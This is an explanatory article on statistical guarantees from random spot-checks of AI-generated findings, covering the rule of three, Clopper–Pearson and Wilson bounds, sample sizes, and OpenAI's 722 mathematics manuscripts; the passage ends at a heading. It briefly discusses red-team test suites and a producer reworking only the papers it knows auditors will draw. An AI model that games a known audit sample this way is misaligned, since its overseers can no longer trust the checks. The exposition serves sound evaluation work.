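# Statistical guarantees from random spot-checks of machine-generated findings

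## What is a random spot-check, and why can it guarantee anything?

A random spot-check is a way of judging a large collection of work by examining a small part of it, chosen at random. Accountants and factory inspectors have used the method for generations. It is now relevant to checking the work of AI systems, which produce mathematical proofs, bug reports and summaries faster than qualified people can read them.

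OpenAI provided an unusually large example on 6 October 2026. It posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, on 372 mathematical problems, in a public repository, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts are grouped into 372 "result families", each of which can hold a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Roughly 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to the repository's own description, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). However, *LeanReviewBench* (2026) identifies one manuscript in the collection whose Lean version omits a condition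 that the paper requires.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The company revised 14 more. It had warned from the start that results without a Lean version might contain errors, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported.

Three in 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the errors somebody happened to find, and reports disagree about who found them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable,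 which could mean 60% or 99% of them, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Suppose a reader can pay referees to check 60 of the 722. If the reader picks the 60 by lottery and the referees find nothing wrong, the reader can state at 95% confidence that at most 33 of the 722 (4.6%) are wrong. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of checks, gives 5%. If the reader picks the 60 in some other way, a clean result proves nothing about the remaining 662 without further assumptions.

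### The terms, and an example with ten findings

A *finding* is one unit of machine output that someone can judge right or wrong, such as a claim, a proof or a bug report. The *body of output* is the fixed, listed set of N findings from which the sample comes. Here each manuscript counts as one finding, so N is 722. The *error rate* is the share of findings in the body that are wrong by a stated standard.

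The definition of "wrong" can change the answer a lot. If it means that OpenAI had to withdraw the manuscript, the known count is 3. If it means that the manuscript needed any correction, the count is 17, with corrections ranging from proof repairs to "one correction to an obsolete citation". The line between withdrawn and revised isn't clean either, since The Conversation described some of the corrected papers as having had flaws that invalidated their conclusions, according to Infobae. The reader has to settle the standard before the referees start, because otherwise it is too easy to see a broken lemma in paper 41 and decide that such lemmas don't count.

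The same goes for the *tolerable error rate*, the highest error rate the user will accept. A mathematician looking for ideas might accept 20%, while one who plans to build on these theorems for years would want a much lower rate.

A *uniform random sample* is a set of n findings drawn so that every set of that size is equally likely. A *spot-check* means checking such a sample instead of all the findings. A sample is *clean* if the checker (the person, program or model that judges each finding) finds no errors in it.

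Suppose two of ten findings are wrong, and three of the ten are drawn at random. There are 120 possible samples, of which 56 contain neither wrong finding, 56 contain exactly one and 8 contain both. The sample will therefore contain no wrong findings 47% of the time, so we shouldn't read much into three checks. But averaged over all 120 samples, the share of wrong findings is (56 × 1 + 8 × 2) / (120 × 3) = 20%, exactly the error rate among all ten findings.

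The *confidence level* describes how often a rule for drawing conclusions is right across all the samples that could have been drawn. Consider the rule "after a clean sample of three, state that at most five of the ten findings are wrong". The statement is false only if six or more are wrong. If exactly six are wrong, 4 of the 120 possible samples are clean, so the rule produces a false statement in 3.3% of draws. If more than six are wrong, that percentage is lower. A 95% confidence level allows up to 5%, so the rule meets it. The rule "at most four" does not, because if five findings are wrong, 10 of the 120 samples are clean, or 8.3%. Five out of ten is therefore the *95% upper bound* after a clean sample of three, meaning a limit calculated by a method that gives a value below the true error rate in at most 5% of samples.

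That isn't the same as a 95% probability that this particular body has five or fewer wrong findings. Calculating that probability would require a starting assumption about how reliable the AI system is, and the method is appealing because it doesn't need one.

### Why no assumption about the AI system is needed

The count of 56 clean sets did not depend on which two findings were wrong. They could be the first two on the list, or the two longest, or two that share a mistake. In general, if D of the N findings are wrong, then

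$$P(\text{clean sample}) = \binom{N-D}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

which is the number of sets that avoid every wrong finding, divided by the number of all sets. The formula contains N, D and n and nothing else. It has no term for how the model works, how hard the problems were or whether errors clump together.

For 60 manuscripts out of 722 there are about 3 × 10^88 possible sets, too many to list, but the counting is the same. If 72 of the manuscripts are wrong (10%), about one set in 730 is clean, meaning it contains none of them. If someone planted those 72 errors on purpose, in the manuscripts they thought referees would be least keen to open, the chance of a clean sample would still be one in 730, because the saboteur has no influence over which manuscripts are drawn.

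If the 60 manuscripts had been picked some other way, say by taking the first 60 in the repository, a reader would need further assumptions to draw conclusions from them. One could assume that errors have nothing to do with a manuscript's place in the list, that the model makes mistakes here at the same rate as on some earlier test, or that each manuscript has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. The last assumption is doubtful, since a single sign error made three papers wrong. Statisticians call reasoning from such assumptions model-based inference, and reasoning from the random draw alone design-based inference. The assumptions may be true, and sometimes they are the best one can do, but a random draw makes them unnecessary.

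The conclusion applies only to the listed findings from which the sample was drawn. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A sample from the 722 published papers therefore supports no conclusion about the unpublished attempts.

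### What makes a draw valid

The counting argument assumes that the set of wrong findings is fixed and that only the sample is random. This leads to three conditions, each easy to break by accident.

First, the output has to be fixed before the sample is drawn. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts in its repository within a day of publication and added two new ones a few weeks later. The additions had no chance of entering a sample from the original 722, so results from that sample don't cover them. Revisions are a more serious problem because they can bias the sample. If OpenAI corrected a manuscript because it was in the sample, and the referee then read the corrected version, the sample would look better than the full set. According to The Free Press Journal, the company records corrections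 as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public, so a reader can define the full set as the 722 files as they stood on 6 October. The resulting error rate would then apply to those files, including the three withdrawn ones.

Second, the draw must be unpredictable to anyone who can affect the output. If the producer knows the 60 numbers in advance, it can work on those 60 papers and leave the other 662 as they are. Even a conscientious team will want to recheck the papers it knows are going to referees. A workable procedure is to number the files, publish the numbered list with the exact version of each, and only then generate the random numbers, using dice thrown in public or a lottery drawn after the list is published.

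Third, the checker has to judge every finding drawn. This may be the hardest condition to meet with research mathematics. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Referees who meet a paper like that will want to skip it or swap it for a more readable one. But unreadable proofs could well be wrong more often than readable ones, and skipping them removes them from the sample. If the referees give up on 6 of the 60 and find the other 54 sound, the reader can't report 54 clean checks out of 54. The safe course is to count the missing 6 as wrong, which gives the sample an error rate of 10%.

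All of this also supposes that the checker's verdicts are right, which for human referees and automatic ones alike is a separate question.

### The size of the sample and the share it covers

The assurance from a spot-check depends mostly on how many findings are checked, not on their share of the collection. Sixty manuscripts are 8.3% of 722, but a collection of a million findings would not need 83,000 checks to give the same assurance. The table gives the chance that a sample contains no wrong findings when 5% of the collection is wrong, with the collection rounded to 720 so that the shares come out even.

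| Findings in the body | Findings checked | Share checked | Chance of a clean sample if 5% are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 10 | 8.3% | 59% |
| 720 | 60 | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 0.006% | 4.6% |

The samples in the first two rows cover the same share of the body, but the smaller one misses the problem more than half the time. The samples in the last three rows have the same number of checks and almost the same chance of missing the problem, although the share covered falls more than a thousandfold.

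The reason is that the first draw hits a wrong finding with probability 5% whatever the size of the body, and so, very nearly, does every later draw. The size of the body comes in only because each draw removes a finding from the pile, which changes the odds for the next one a little. One can see how little from the standard error, the typical distance between the error rate in the sample and the true rate p:

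$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Only the second factor depends on N. For a sample of 60 out of 722 it is 0.96, so with a true error rate of 5% the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if the output were unlimited. The correction always lowers the standard error, but the effect is large only when the sample is a large share of the whole.

### When someone picks the sample by hand

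When experts choose what to check, they pick what they know about or what looks suspicious. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 of the OpenAI manuscripts from his own field. He told New Scientist, according to Infobae, that only seven struck him as relevant and only one had formal verification in Lean. The share for the whole collection is far higher, at 42%, though that counts main results rather than manuscripts. His 30 would therefore have been a poor guide to how much of the other 692 was formally verified.

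*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how far a deliberate choice can move a measured error rate. Six language models answered 180 questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer flagged the responses that made unsupported factual claims. Each flag is a finding here, and it is wrong if the response made no such claim. The scorer's precision is the share of its flags that are right.

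Crayton audited the scorer on two different selections of responses. A "stress" audit of 550 responses deliberately included many high-pressure prompts and ambiguous responses. A representative audit of 288 took 48 responses for each kind of prompt, eight from each model. For the neutral prompt, which just asks the model to reconsider its answer, precision was .667 on the 81 responses in the stress audit and .958 (23 flags out of 24) in the representative audit. The same scorer, on the same kind of prompt, was therefore wrong in 33% of its flags in one audit and 4% in the other. The gap was about as wide for a prompt that appeals to authority (.633 against .966) and narrower for spontaneous answers (.684 against .794).

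A scorer's precision depends partly on how common unsupported claims are among the responses it checks. In the representative audit of the neutral prompt, the scorer caught all 23 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 1 of the 25 other responses, or 4%. If those rates held in a selection where only one response in ten contained an unsupported claim, the scorer would raise 100 correct flags and 36 false ones per 1,000 responses, and its precision would drop to .735. A selection of hard cases can shift the mix in this way, and, as Crayton notes, it may also raise the scorer's error rates both on responses with unsupported claims and on those without.

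The exact figures, and so the size of the gap, are uncertain. Another language model produced the labels that served as the truth, and the representative audit was balanced by model and prompt, so it was not quite a uniform random sample. The .958 figure is based on 24 flags, which is why its 95% interval runs from .80 to .99. The size of the gap doesn't affect Crayton's point that a sample loaded with difficult cases can reveal failures but cannot estimate accuracy for the whole.

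Starting with the suspicious manuscripts is a sensible way to find broken proofs among the 722. But those checks belong in the error-rate calculation only if the random draw also picked those manuscripts.

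## What does a sample prove about the error rate?

A clean sample of 60 manuscripts is consistent with up to 33 wrong ones among the 722. That limit is the largest number of wrong manuscripts the collection could hold without making a clean sample surprising. The rule of three is the simplest version of this calculation.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of the findings is wrong, and that the body of output is so large that removing a few findings doesn't change the odds for the next draw. Each draw then yields a correct finding with probability 1 − p, and n draws in a row all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

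$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At any higher error rate, a clean sample turns up less than 5% of the time, as a 95% upper bound requires.

The shortcut comes from taking logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to 2.996 and p is close to 3/n.

The rule became popular in medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the article's main example and also credits a 1981 note by Louis. In the example, radiologists know that their standard contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule puts the upper limit on the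 new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%. This is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the clean record can't show that the new one is any safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same formula to surgeons who were claiming zero complications in their operations.

For other confidence levels, 0.05 becomes the allowed failure rate, and the constant 3.00 becomes 2.30 at 90% confidence, 4.61 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. The table gives the exact bound after a clean sample, with the approximation in brackets.

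| Clean checks | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20.6% (23.0%) | 25.9% (30.0%) | 36.9% (46.1%) | 49.9% (69.1%) |
| 30 | 7.4% (7.7%) | 9.5% (10.0%) | 14.2% (15.4%) | 20.6% (23.0%) |
| 100 | 2.28% (2.30%) | 2.95% (3.00%) | 4.50% (4.61%) | 6.67% (6.91%) |
| 300 | 0.76% (0.77%) | 0.99% (1.00%) | 1.52% (1.54%) | 2.28% (2.30%) |

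Extra confidence is fairly cheap. Cutting the allowed failure rate fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, only multiplies the bound by about 2.3.

The approximation is safe to use because it always overstates the bound. In Browne and Eddings (2002), comments on *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Richard Browne calculated that the overstatement is 20% or more for fewer than nine checks, 7.8% for 20 and still slightly above 2% for 80. He suggested 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact value for any sample of three or more. His exact formula contains a misprint, 0.95 in place of 0.05, which would give a bound of 0.09% for 60 clean checks instead of the correct 4.9%. Winkler and his co-authors corrected the misprint in their reply.

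*A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) derives 3/(n + 1), nearly identical to 3/n, by a Bayesian method that assumes every error rate is equally likely beforehand. The two numbers are interchangeable in practice, but only the Bayesian one describes the probable error rate of this particular body of output.

### The exact limit for a fixed list

The rule of three treats the number of findings as unlimited. For a list of N findings, the exact bound is the largest number D of wrong findings for which the chance of a clean sample, given by the formula in the previous section, is still more than 5%. With 60 checks out of 722 manuscripts, that chance is 5.3% if 33 are wrong and 4.9% if 34 are, so the bound is 33 manuscripts, or 4.6%.

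This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes the number of marked items in a sample drawn without putting anything back. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) traces confidence limits of this kind to Konijn in 1973 and Buonaccorsi in 1987. It introduces a faster method for two-sided limits that keeps the average interval as short as possible.

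Ignoring the size of the list costs little here. The formula for an unlimited body gives 4.9%, or 35 manuscripts, and the rule of three gives 36. The gap widens when the sample is a large part of the list. If referees checked half of the 722 and found nothing wrong, the exact bound would be 4 wrong manuscripts, while the rule of three would still allow 6. A good approximation for a clean sample is

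$$D \approx \left(1 - 0.05^{1/n}\right)\left(N - \frac{n-1}{2}\right), \text{ rounded down}$$

The second factor is roughly the average size of the pile during sampling, since an average of (n − 1)/2 findings have been removed before each draw. The formula gives 33.7 for 60 checks and 4.5 for 361, and rounding down gives the correct answers.

### When the sample contains errors

Suppose the referees find two broken manuscripts among the 60. The same reasoning applies, except that the surprising event is now "two errors or fewer" instead of "no errors". In general, after x errors in n checks, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

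$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. When x = 0, only the first term remains, which is again (1 − p)^n. For larger x there is no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x).

For low error rates, we can again get the bound by dividing a constant by n. The constant is 3.00 if the sample has no errors, 4.74 if it has one, 6.30 if it has two and 7.75 if it has three. The first error raises the bound by more than half, and each later error adds a little less than the last. The table applies this to 60 checks from the 722 manuscripts.

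| Errors found in 60 | Constant divided by 60 | Clopper–Pearson | Exact for a list of 722 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.6% (33 wrong) |
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.7% | 7.3% (53 wrong) |
| 2 | 10.5% | 10.1% | 9.8% (71 wrong) |
| 3 | 12.9% | 12.4% | 12.0% (87 wrong) |

The referees found two errors in 60, an observed rate of 3.3%, so the bound is about three times that rate. The gap between the bound and the observed rate narrows as the sample grows.

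Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave two language models questions about small artificial tables in which one decisive entry was missing. The instructions defined missing as unknown, and the models could have fetched the entry with a single tool call. Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without looking up the entry in 33 of 512 responses, or 6.4%, with an upper bound of 8.5% on the true rate. Gemma 4 never did so in 512 responses, which gives an upper bound of 0.58% (the rule of three gives 0.59%).

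Bronder also gives a lower bound of 4.75% for Qwen. Each of his limits is one-sided and has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence for the range from 4.75% to 8.5%. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, which raises the upper limit after a clean sample from 3/n to about 3.7/n. The one-sided limit usually suits a spot-check better, because the concern is that the error rate is too high, but software often produces the two-sided interval by default.

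A bigger problem is that the 512 responses came from only 256 prompts, with two responses to each, and Bronder points out that such pairs aren't independent in the way the formula assumes. The most cautious fix is to count each prompt once, which makes Gemma's result 0 out of 256 and doubles its upper bound to 1.2%. The dependence looks mild for Qwen, since two prompts produced the failure both times and about one would be expected to if the responses were independent. Bronder claims the rates only for these two setups on these tasks, because he didn't draw the prompts from any larger list.

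### Why the usual plus-or-minus formula fails

Most people who have taken a statistics course learned a different formula for the uncertainty of a percentage. If p̂ is the share of errors in the sample, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald, or standard, 95% interval for an error rate is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of errors found in n checks. If a sample contains no errors, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the sample had 60 checks or three. With one error in 60, it runs from −1.6% to 4.9%, although an error rate can't be negative. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that in clinical studies the common approximations don't work when no adverse events occur, and that researchers often report no interval at all.

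This formula performs worst at the low error rates that users hope for. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 60 contains no errors 55% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 45% of samples.

A larger sample doesn't reliably improve the interval's coverage, which is the share of samples whose interval contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed this in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 checks and then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their interval extends just past 0.5% at 591 checks but stops just short of it at 592, so they all miss the true rate at once. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 checks, then drops to 85.2%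 at 954.

Textbooks usually recommend the formula only when np(1 − p), roughly the expected number of errors, is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition, because p is unknown. Even when np(1 − p) is at least 10 and the sample is very large, coverage can fall to 92.6% or lower.

The formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is also common in AI evaluation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated results for language models. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and checked how often each interval contained the true accuracy. The nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. These rates are averages over all accuracies, and the formula does best on middling ones, so its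 intervals will miss more often when someone audits a good system, whose accuracy is close to 100%.

### Which interval to use instead

Both groups recommend the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927. It contains the error rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. Its formula computes the spread from each candidate rate instead of from the sample's rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the sample has no errors. In that case, its upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

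Brown and colleagues also recommend the Jeffreys interval for small samples. It starts from a prior distribution that puts extra weight on rates near 0% and 100%, updates it with the sample, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. After x errors in n checks, the limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. When x is zero, Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to 0%.

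Here are all four for a sample of 30, as two-sided 95% intervals.

| Errors in 30 checks | Plus-or-minus | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 8.0% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 1 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% | 0.4% to 14.5% | 0.1% to 17.2% |
| 3 | −0.7% to 20.7% | 3.5% to 25.6% | 2.9% to 24.3% | 2.1% to 26.5% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval is the widest in every row. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer and colleagues also prefer the Wilson interval for this reason. The criticism is partly fair. With 60 checks, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is never below 4.9%, so if the true error rate is 4%, the bound is right every time, not just 95% of the time.

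I don't think the complaint is relevant to a guarantee, though, and Brown and colleagues make an exception for users who insist on at least the stated coverage. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals have coverage close to 95% on average over the possible error rates, but 95% coverage isn't guaranteed at each rate, and they fall short at low rates. After 30 clean checks, for example, the Jeffreys upper limit is 8.0%. If the true rate is 8.1%, a sample of 30 is clean 7.9% of the time, so the limit is too low at least that often, while a two-sided 95% interval should miss at that end at most 2.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues noticed this problem, and their modified Jeffreys interval replaces the limit with 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is the Clopper–Pearson limit.

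The one-sided Wilson bound has the same weakness. After 60 clean checks it is 4.3%, while the exact bound is 4.9%. If the true rate is just above 4.3%, about 7% of samples will be clean and give a bound that is too low. No method that keeps the 95% guarantee for an unlimited body of findings can give an upper limit below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n clean checks. If it did, the limit would be false in more than 5% of samples whenever the true rate lay between the two values. The Wilson interval is a sensible choice for error bars on a benchmark score, but someone who has to certify an upper limit should use Clopper–Pearson, or the hypergeometric version if the list is short.

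### What "95%" means

The 5% failure rate applies across all samples, both clean ones and those with errors, so it doesn't imply that 95% of the statements people make after clean samples are true.

Suppose 1,000 readers each check 60 manuscripts at random, each from a different collection of 722 in which exactly 72 are wrong. From the earlier table, a reader who finds no errors states an upper limit of 33 wrong manuscripts, a reader who finds one states 53, and a reader who finds two states 71. These limits are all false because they are below 72. Readers who find three or more errors state a limit of at least 87, which is true. About 47 of the 1,000 readers state a false limit, so the method's guarantee holds. But one or two of those 47 will have found no errors, and in these collections every reader who finds no errors states a false limit.

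If the 1,000 collections had contained no errors, every such statement would have been true. A sample can't show which of these situations is the real one, so the 95% is not the probability that the statement is true of one particular collection. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as giving that probability.

After 60 clean checks, the error rate that best fits the data is zero. The 4.9% bound is the highest rate the data don't rule out at 95% confidence, not an estimate of the actual rate. A clean sample also can't show that any errors exist. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies Clopper–Pearson limits to harmful output, lists this as a drawback of the method, because the lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output.

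Winkler and colleagues show how treating the bound as an estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the test's false-positive rate. Using that bound as the rate, which may seem cautious, gives a chance of under 2% that the baby has the disease. Winkler and colleagues' own best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%. The bound makes the danger look smaller because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive test weaker evidence of disease.

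A clean sample doesn't predict that the next one will be clean. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), on software that flags AI-written passages, makes this point about its own plan to audit false alerts. If the true error rate is 1%, two independent samples of 60 will both be clean only 30% of the time, so finding an error in the second doesn't show that the first result was wrong.

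### Errors of unequal severity

The analysis so far counts every wrong finding as one error, whether it is an invalid proof or an outdated citation. Someone who will act on the findings may care more about the total damage. We can assign each finding a *loss*, which is zero if the finding is correct and at most L if it is wrong. The relevant quantity is then the average loss over all the findings.

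If a sample of n findings contains no errors, at most a share 3/n of all findings is wrong. If no wrong finding causes a loss greater than L, the average loss per finding is at most 3L/n, even if every undetected error is of the worst kind. After 60 clean checks, this limit is 5% of L. But the calculation requires a known value for L, and if a single wrong finding could do unlimited damage, a sample puts no limit on the average loss.

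Mixed losses are harder, because the sample now contains errors of different sizes and counting them is no longer enough. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the following limit with 95% confidence:

$$\text{average loss} \le \text{average loss in the sample} + L\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's bound holds for any mixture of losses between zero and L, including when the sample is drawn from a finite list. *Exponential bounds for the hypergeometric distribution* (2015) recounts a sharper version by Serfling for finite lists. For 60 checks out of 722, Serfling's version only reduces the added margin from 15.8% of L to 15.1%.

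That margin is more than three times the 5% from the rule of three, and it shrinks much more slowly, with the square root of n. Getting it down to 5% of L takes 600 checks, compared with 59 clean ones for the same limit, and getting it down to 1% takes about 15,000, compared with 299. The margin is this wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of losses, where half the findings have a loss of zero and the other half a loss of L. A collection with few errors has a far smaller spread, but that doesn't reduce the margin. *COIN* (2025), a method that lets a language model answer only when its uncertainty is low, derives both a Clopper–Pearson and a Hoeffding limit for the share of wrong answers. For right-or-wrong verdicts like those, the Clopper–Pearson limit is tighter when the sample is small.

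Sorting errors into classes before checking starts often makes Hoeffding's inequality unnecessary. Suppose a broken proof causes a loss of L and a misprint a hundredth of that, and 60 checks turn up three misprints and no broken proofs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the average loss to about 16% of L. Treating the misprints as broken proofs gives 12.4%. It is better to compute one limit for broken proofs and another for errors of any kind, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together at 95%. Broken proofs then make up at most 6.0% of the findings and errors of any kind at most 13.9%, which limits the average loss to about 6% of L.

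## How many findings must be checked as the tolerable error rate shrinks?

Sixty clean checks put an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate. A limit of 1% takes about five times as many, and a limit of 0.1% about fifty times as many. For a tolerable error rate p in a large body of output, the exact number comes from solving the equation behind the rule of three for n instead of p:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

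The table gives the smallest whole number that satisfies this, and the equivalent for 99.9% confidence. The last column assumes that each check takes an expert 8 hours and that an expert works 1,700 hours a year.

| Tolerable error rate | Clean checks, 95% confidence | Clean checks, 99.9% confidence | Person-years, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 135 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 1.4 |
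| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 141 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 | 14,100 |

These are minimum sizes, which assume that the sample contains no errors. A sample this large will often contain an error even when the output's error rate is within the limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same 95% figures for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output and each trial is a prompt instead of a finding. On size alone, seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit could support a limit of 1%, because they have at least 299 prompts. None could support 0.1%, because the largest has 2,100. AdvBench, a widely cited suite, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to that suite.

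This calculation is worth doing before the checking starts. *RubricWorld* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, marks a claim as unsupported if the sample is too small to prove it even with a perfect result. By the same test, a reader who can check only 100 findings already knows that they can't certify a 1% error rate.

### Why a lower error rate costs more than extra confidence

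If one finding in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains one wrong finding on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. With 2,000 checks, the chance of finding no errors falls to 14%, and with 3,000 it falls to 5%. To keep that chance at 5%, the sample has to be large enough to contain three errors on average when the error rate is at the tolerable limit, p. If p is ten times smaller, this takes ten times as many checks, so the number of checks grows as 1/p.

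Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra checks than lowering the tolerable error rate by the same factor, because the chances of each check finding no error multiply. In this example, every additional 2,300 checks or so divide the chance of an error-free sample by ten. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence, which cuts that chance fifty-fold, therefore takes only 3,910 more checks, or 2.3 times as many in all. Cutting the tolerable error rate fifty-fold would make the sample fifty times as large.

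This helps anyone who has to make many statements. An auditor who certifies 50 bodies of output and wants to be 95% confident that all 50 limits hold can allow each statement a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This requires 2.3 times as many checks per body as certifying a single body with 95% confidence.

Short lists need fewer checks. To show that at most 7 of the 722 OpenAI manuscripts (1%) are wrong, 225 checks are enough if none finds an error, compared with 299 for an unlimited list. Showing that the error rate is below one in 722 would mean showing that no manuscript is wrong.

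### The cost in working time

If each check takes 8 hours, one expert needs about a year and five months to certify that the error rate is below 1%. A team of 14 could certify a rate below 0.1% in a year and below 0.01% in a decade. Refereeing a long mathematical proof may well take more than a day, which would increase these times proportionally.

If each check takes h hours, certifying an error rate of at most p takes about 3h/p hours. Making checks ten times faster therefore reduces the work as much as accepting a tenfold higher error rate. Comparing an extracted fact with its source might take five minutes. At that speed, certifying an error rate of 0.01% takes about 1.5 person-years instead of 141, but certifying one in a million still takes about 150.

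### When the output grows

For a fixed tolerable error rate, the number of findings that must be checked hardly depends on the total number of findings. But a fixed rate allows more errors as the total grows. A 1% rate allows 100 wrong findings among 10,000 and 10,000 among a million. That may be fine for a reader who looks up one finding at a time, but it is harder to accept if every error causes separate harm, as when each false bug report wastes a developer's afternoon.

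Suppose instead that the user will tolerate at most D wrong findings, however large the body is. The tolerable rate is then D/N, and the number of clean checks is about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{D/N} = \frac{3N}{D}$$

With 10,000 findings and 100 tolerable errors, this gives 300 checks. If the number of findings grows a hundredfold to a million and the tolerable errors stay at 100, the number of checks also grows a hundredfold, to 30,000. At 8 hours a check, that is 141 person-years of work.

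The share of the body that the experts check is the same in both cases, at 3/D or 3%. This may look odd, since samples covering equal shares can give very different assurance about an error rate. But each wrong finding has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. If there are D + 1 wrong findings, one more than the user will tolerate, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about (1 − n/N)^(D+1). Setting this to 5% gives

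$$\frac{n}{N} \approx 1 - 0.05^{1/(D+1)}$$

For 100 tolerable errors in a million findings, 29,224 findings (2.9%) must be checked, which is close to the 30,000 given by 3N/D. This approximation overestimates the number of checks when D, the number of tolerable errors, is small. For 10 tolerable errors, it gives 30% of the findings, while the more accurate formula gives 24%.

If a later OpenAI release had 7,220 manuscripts instead of 722, and readers still wanted to show that at most 33 were wrong, they would need 608 clean checks instead of 60.

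If the number of findings grows but the number of experts doesn't, the experts can only certify a higher limit on the total number of errors. A team that can do 3,000 checks a year can show that 100,000 findings contain at most about 100 errors. If the AI system produces a million findings a year, the same team can only show that they contain at most about 1,000 errors.

### Measuring a rate takes more checks than limiting it

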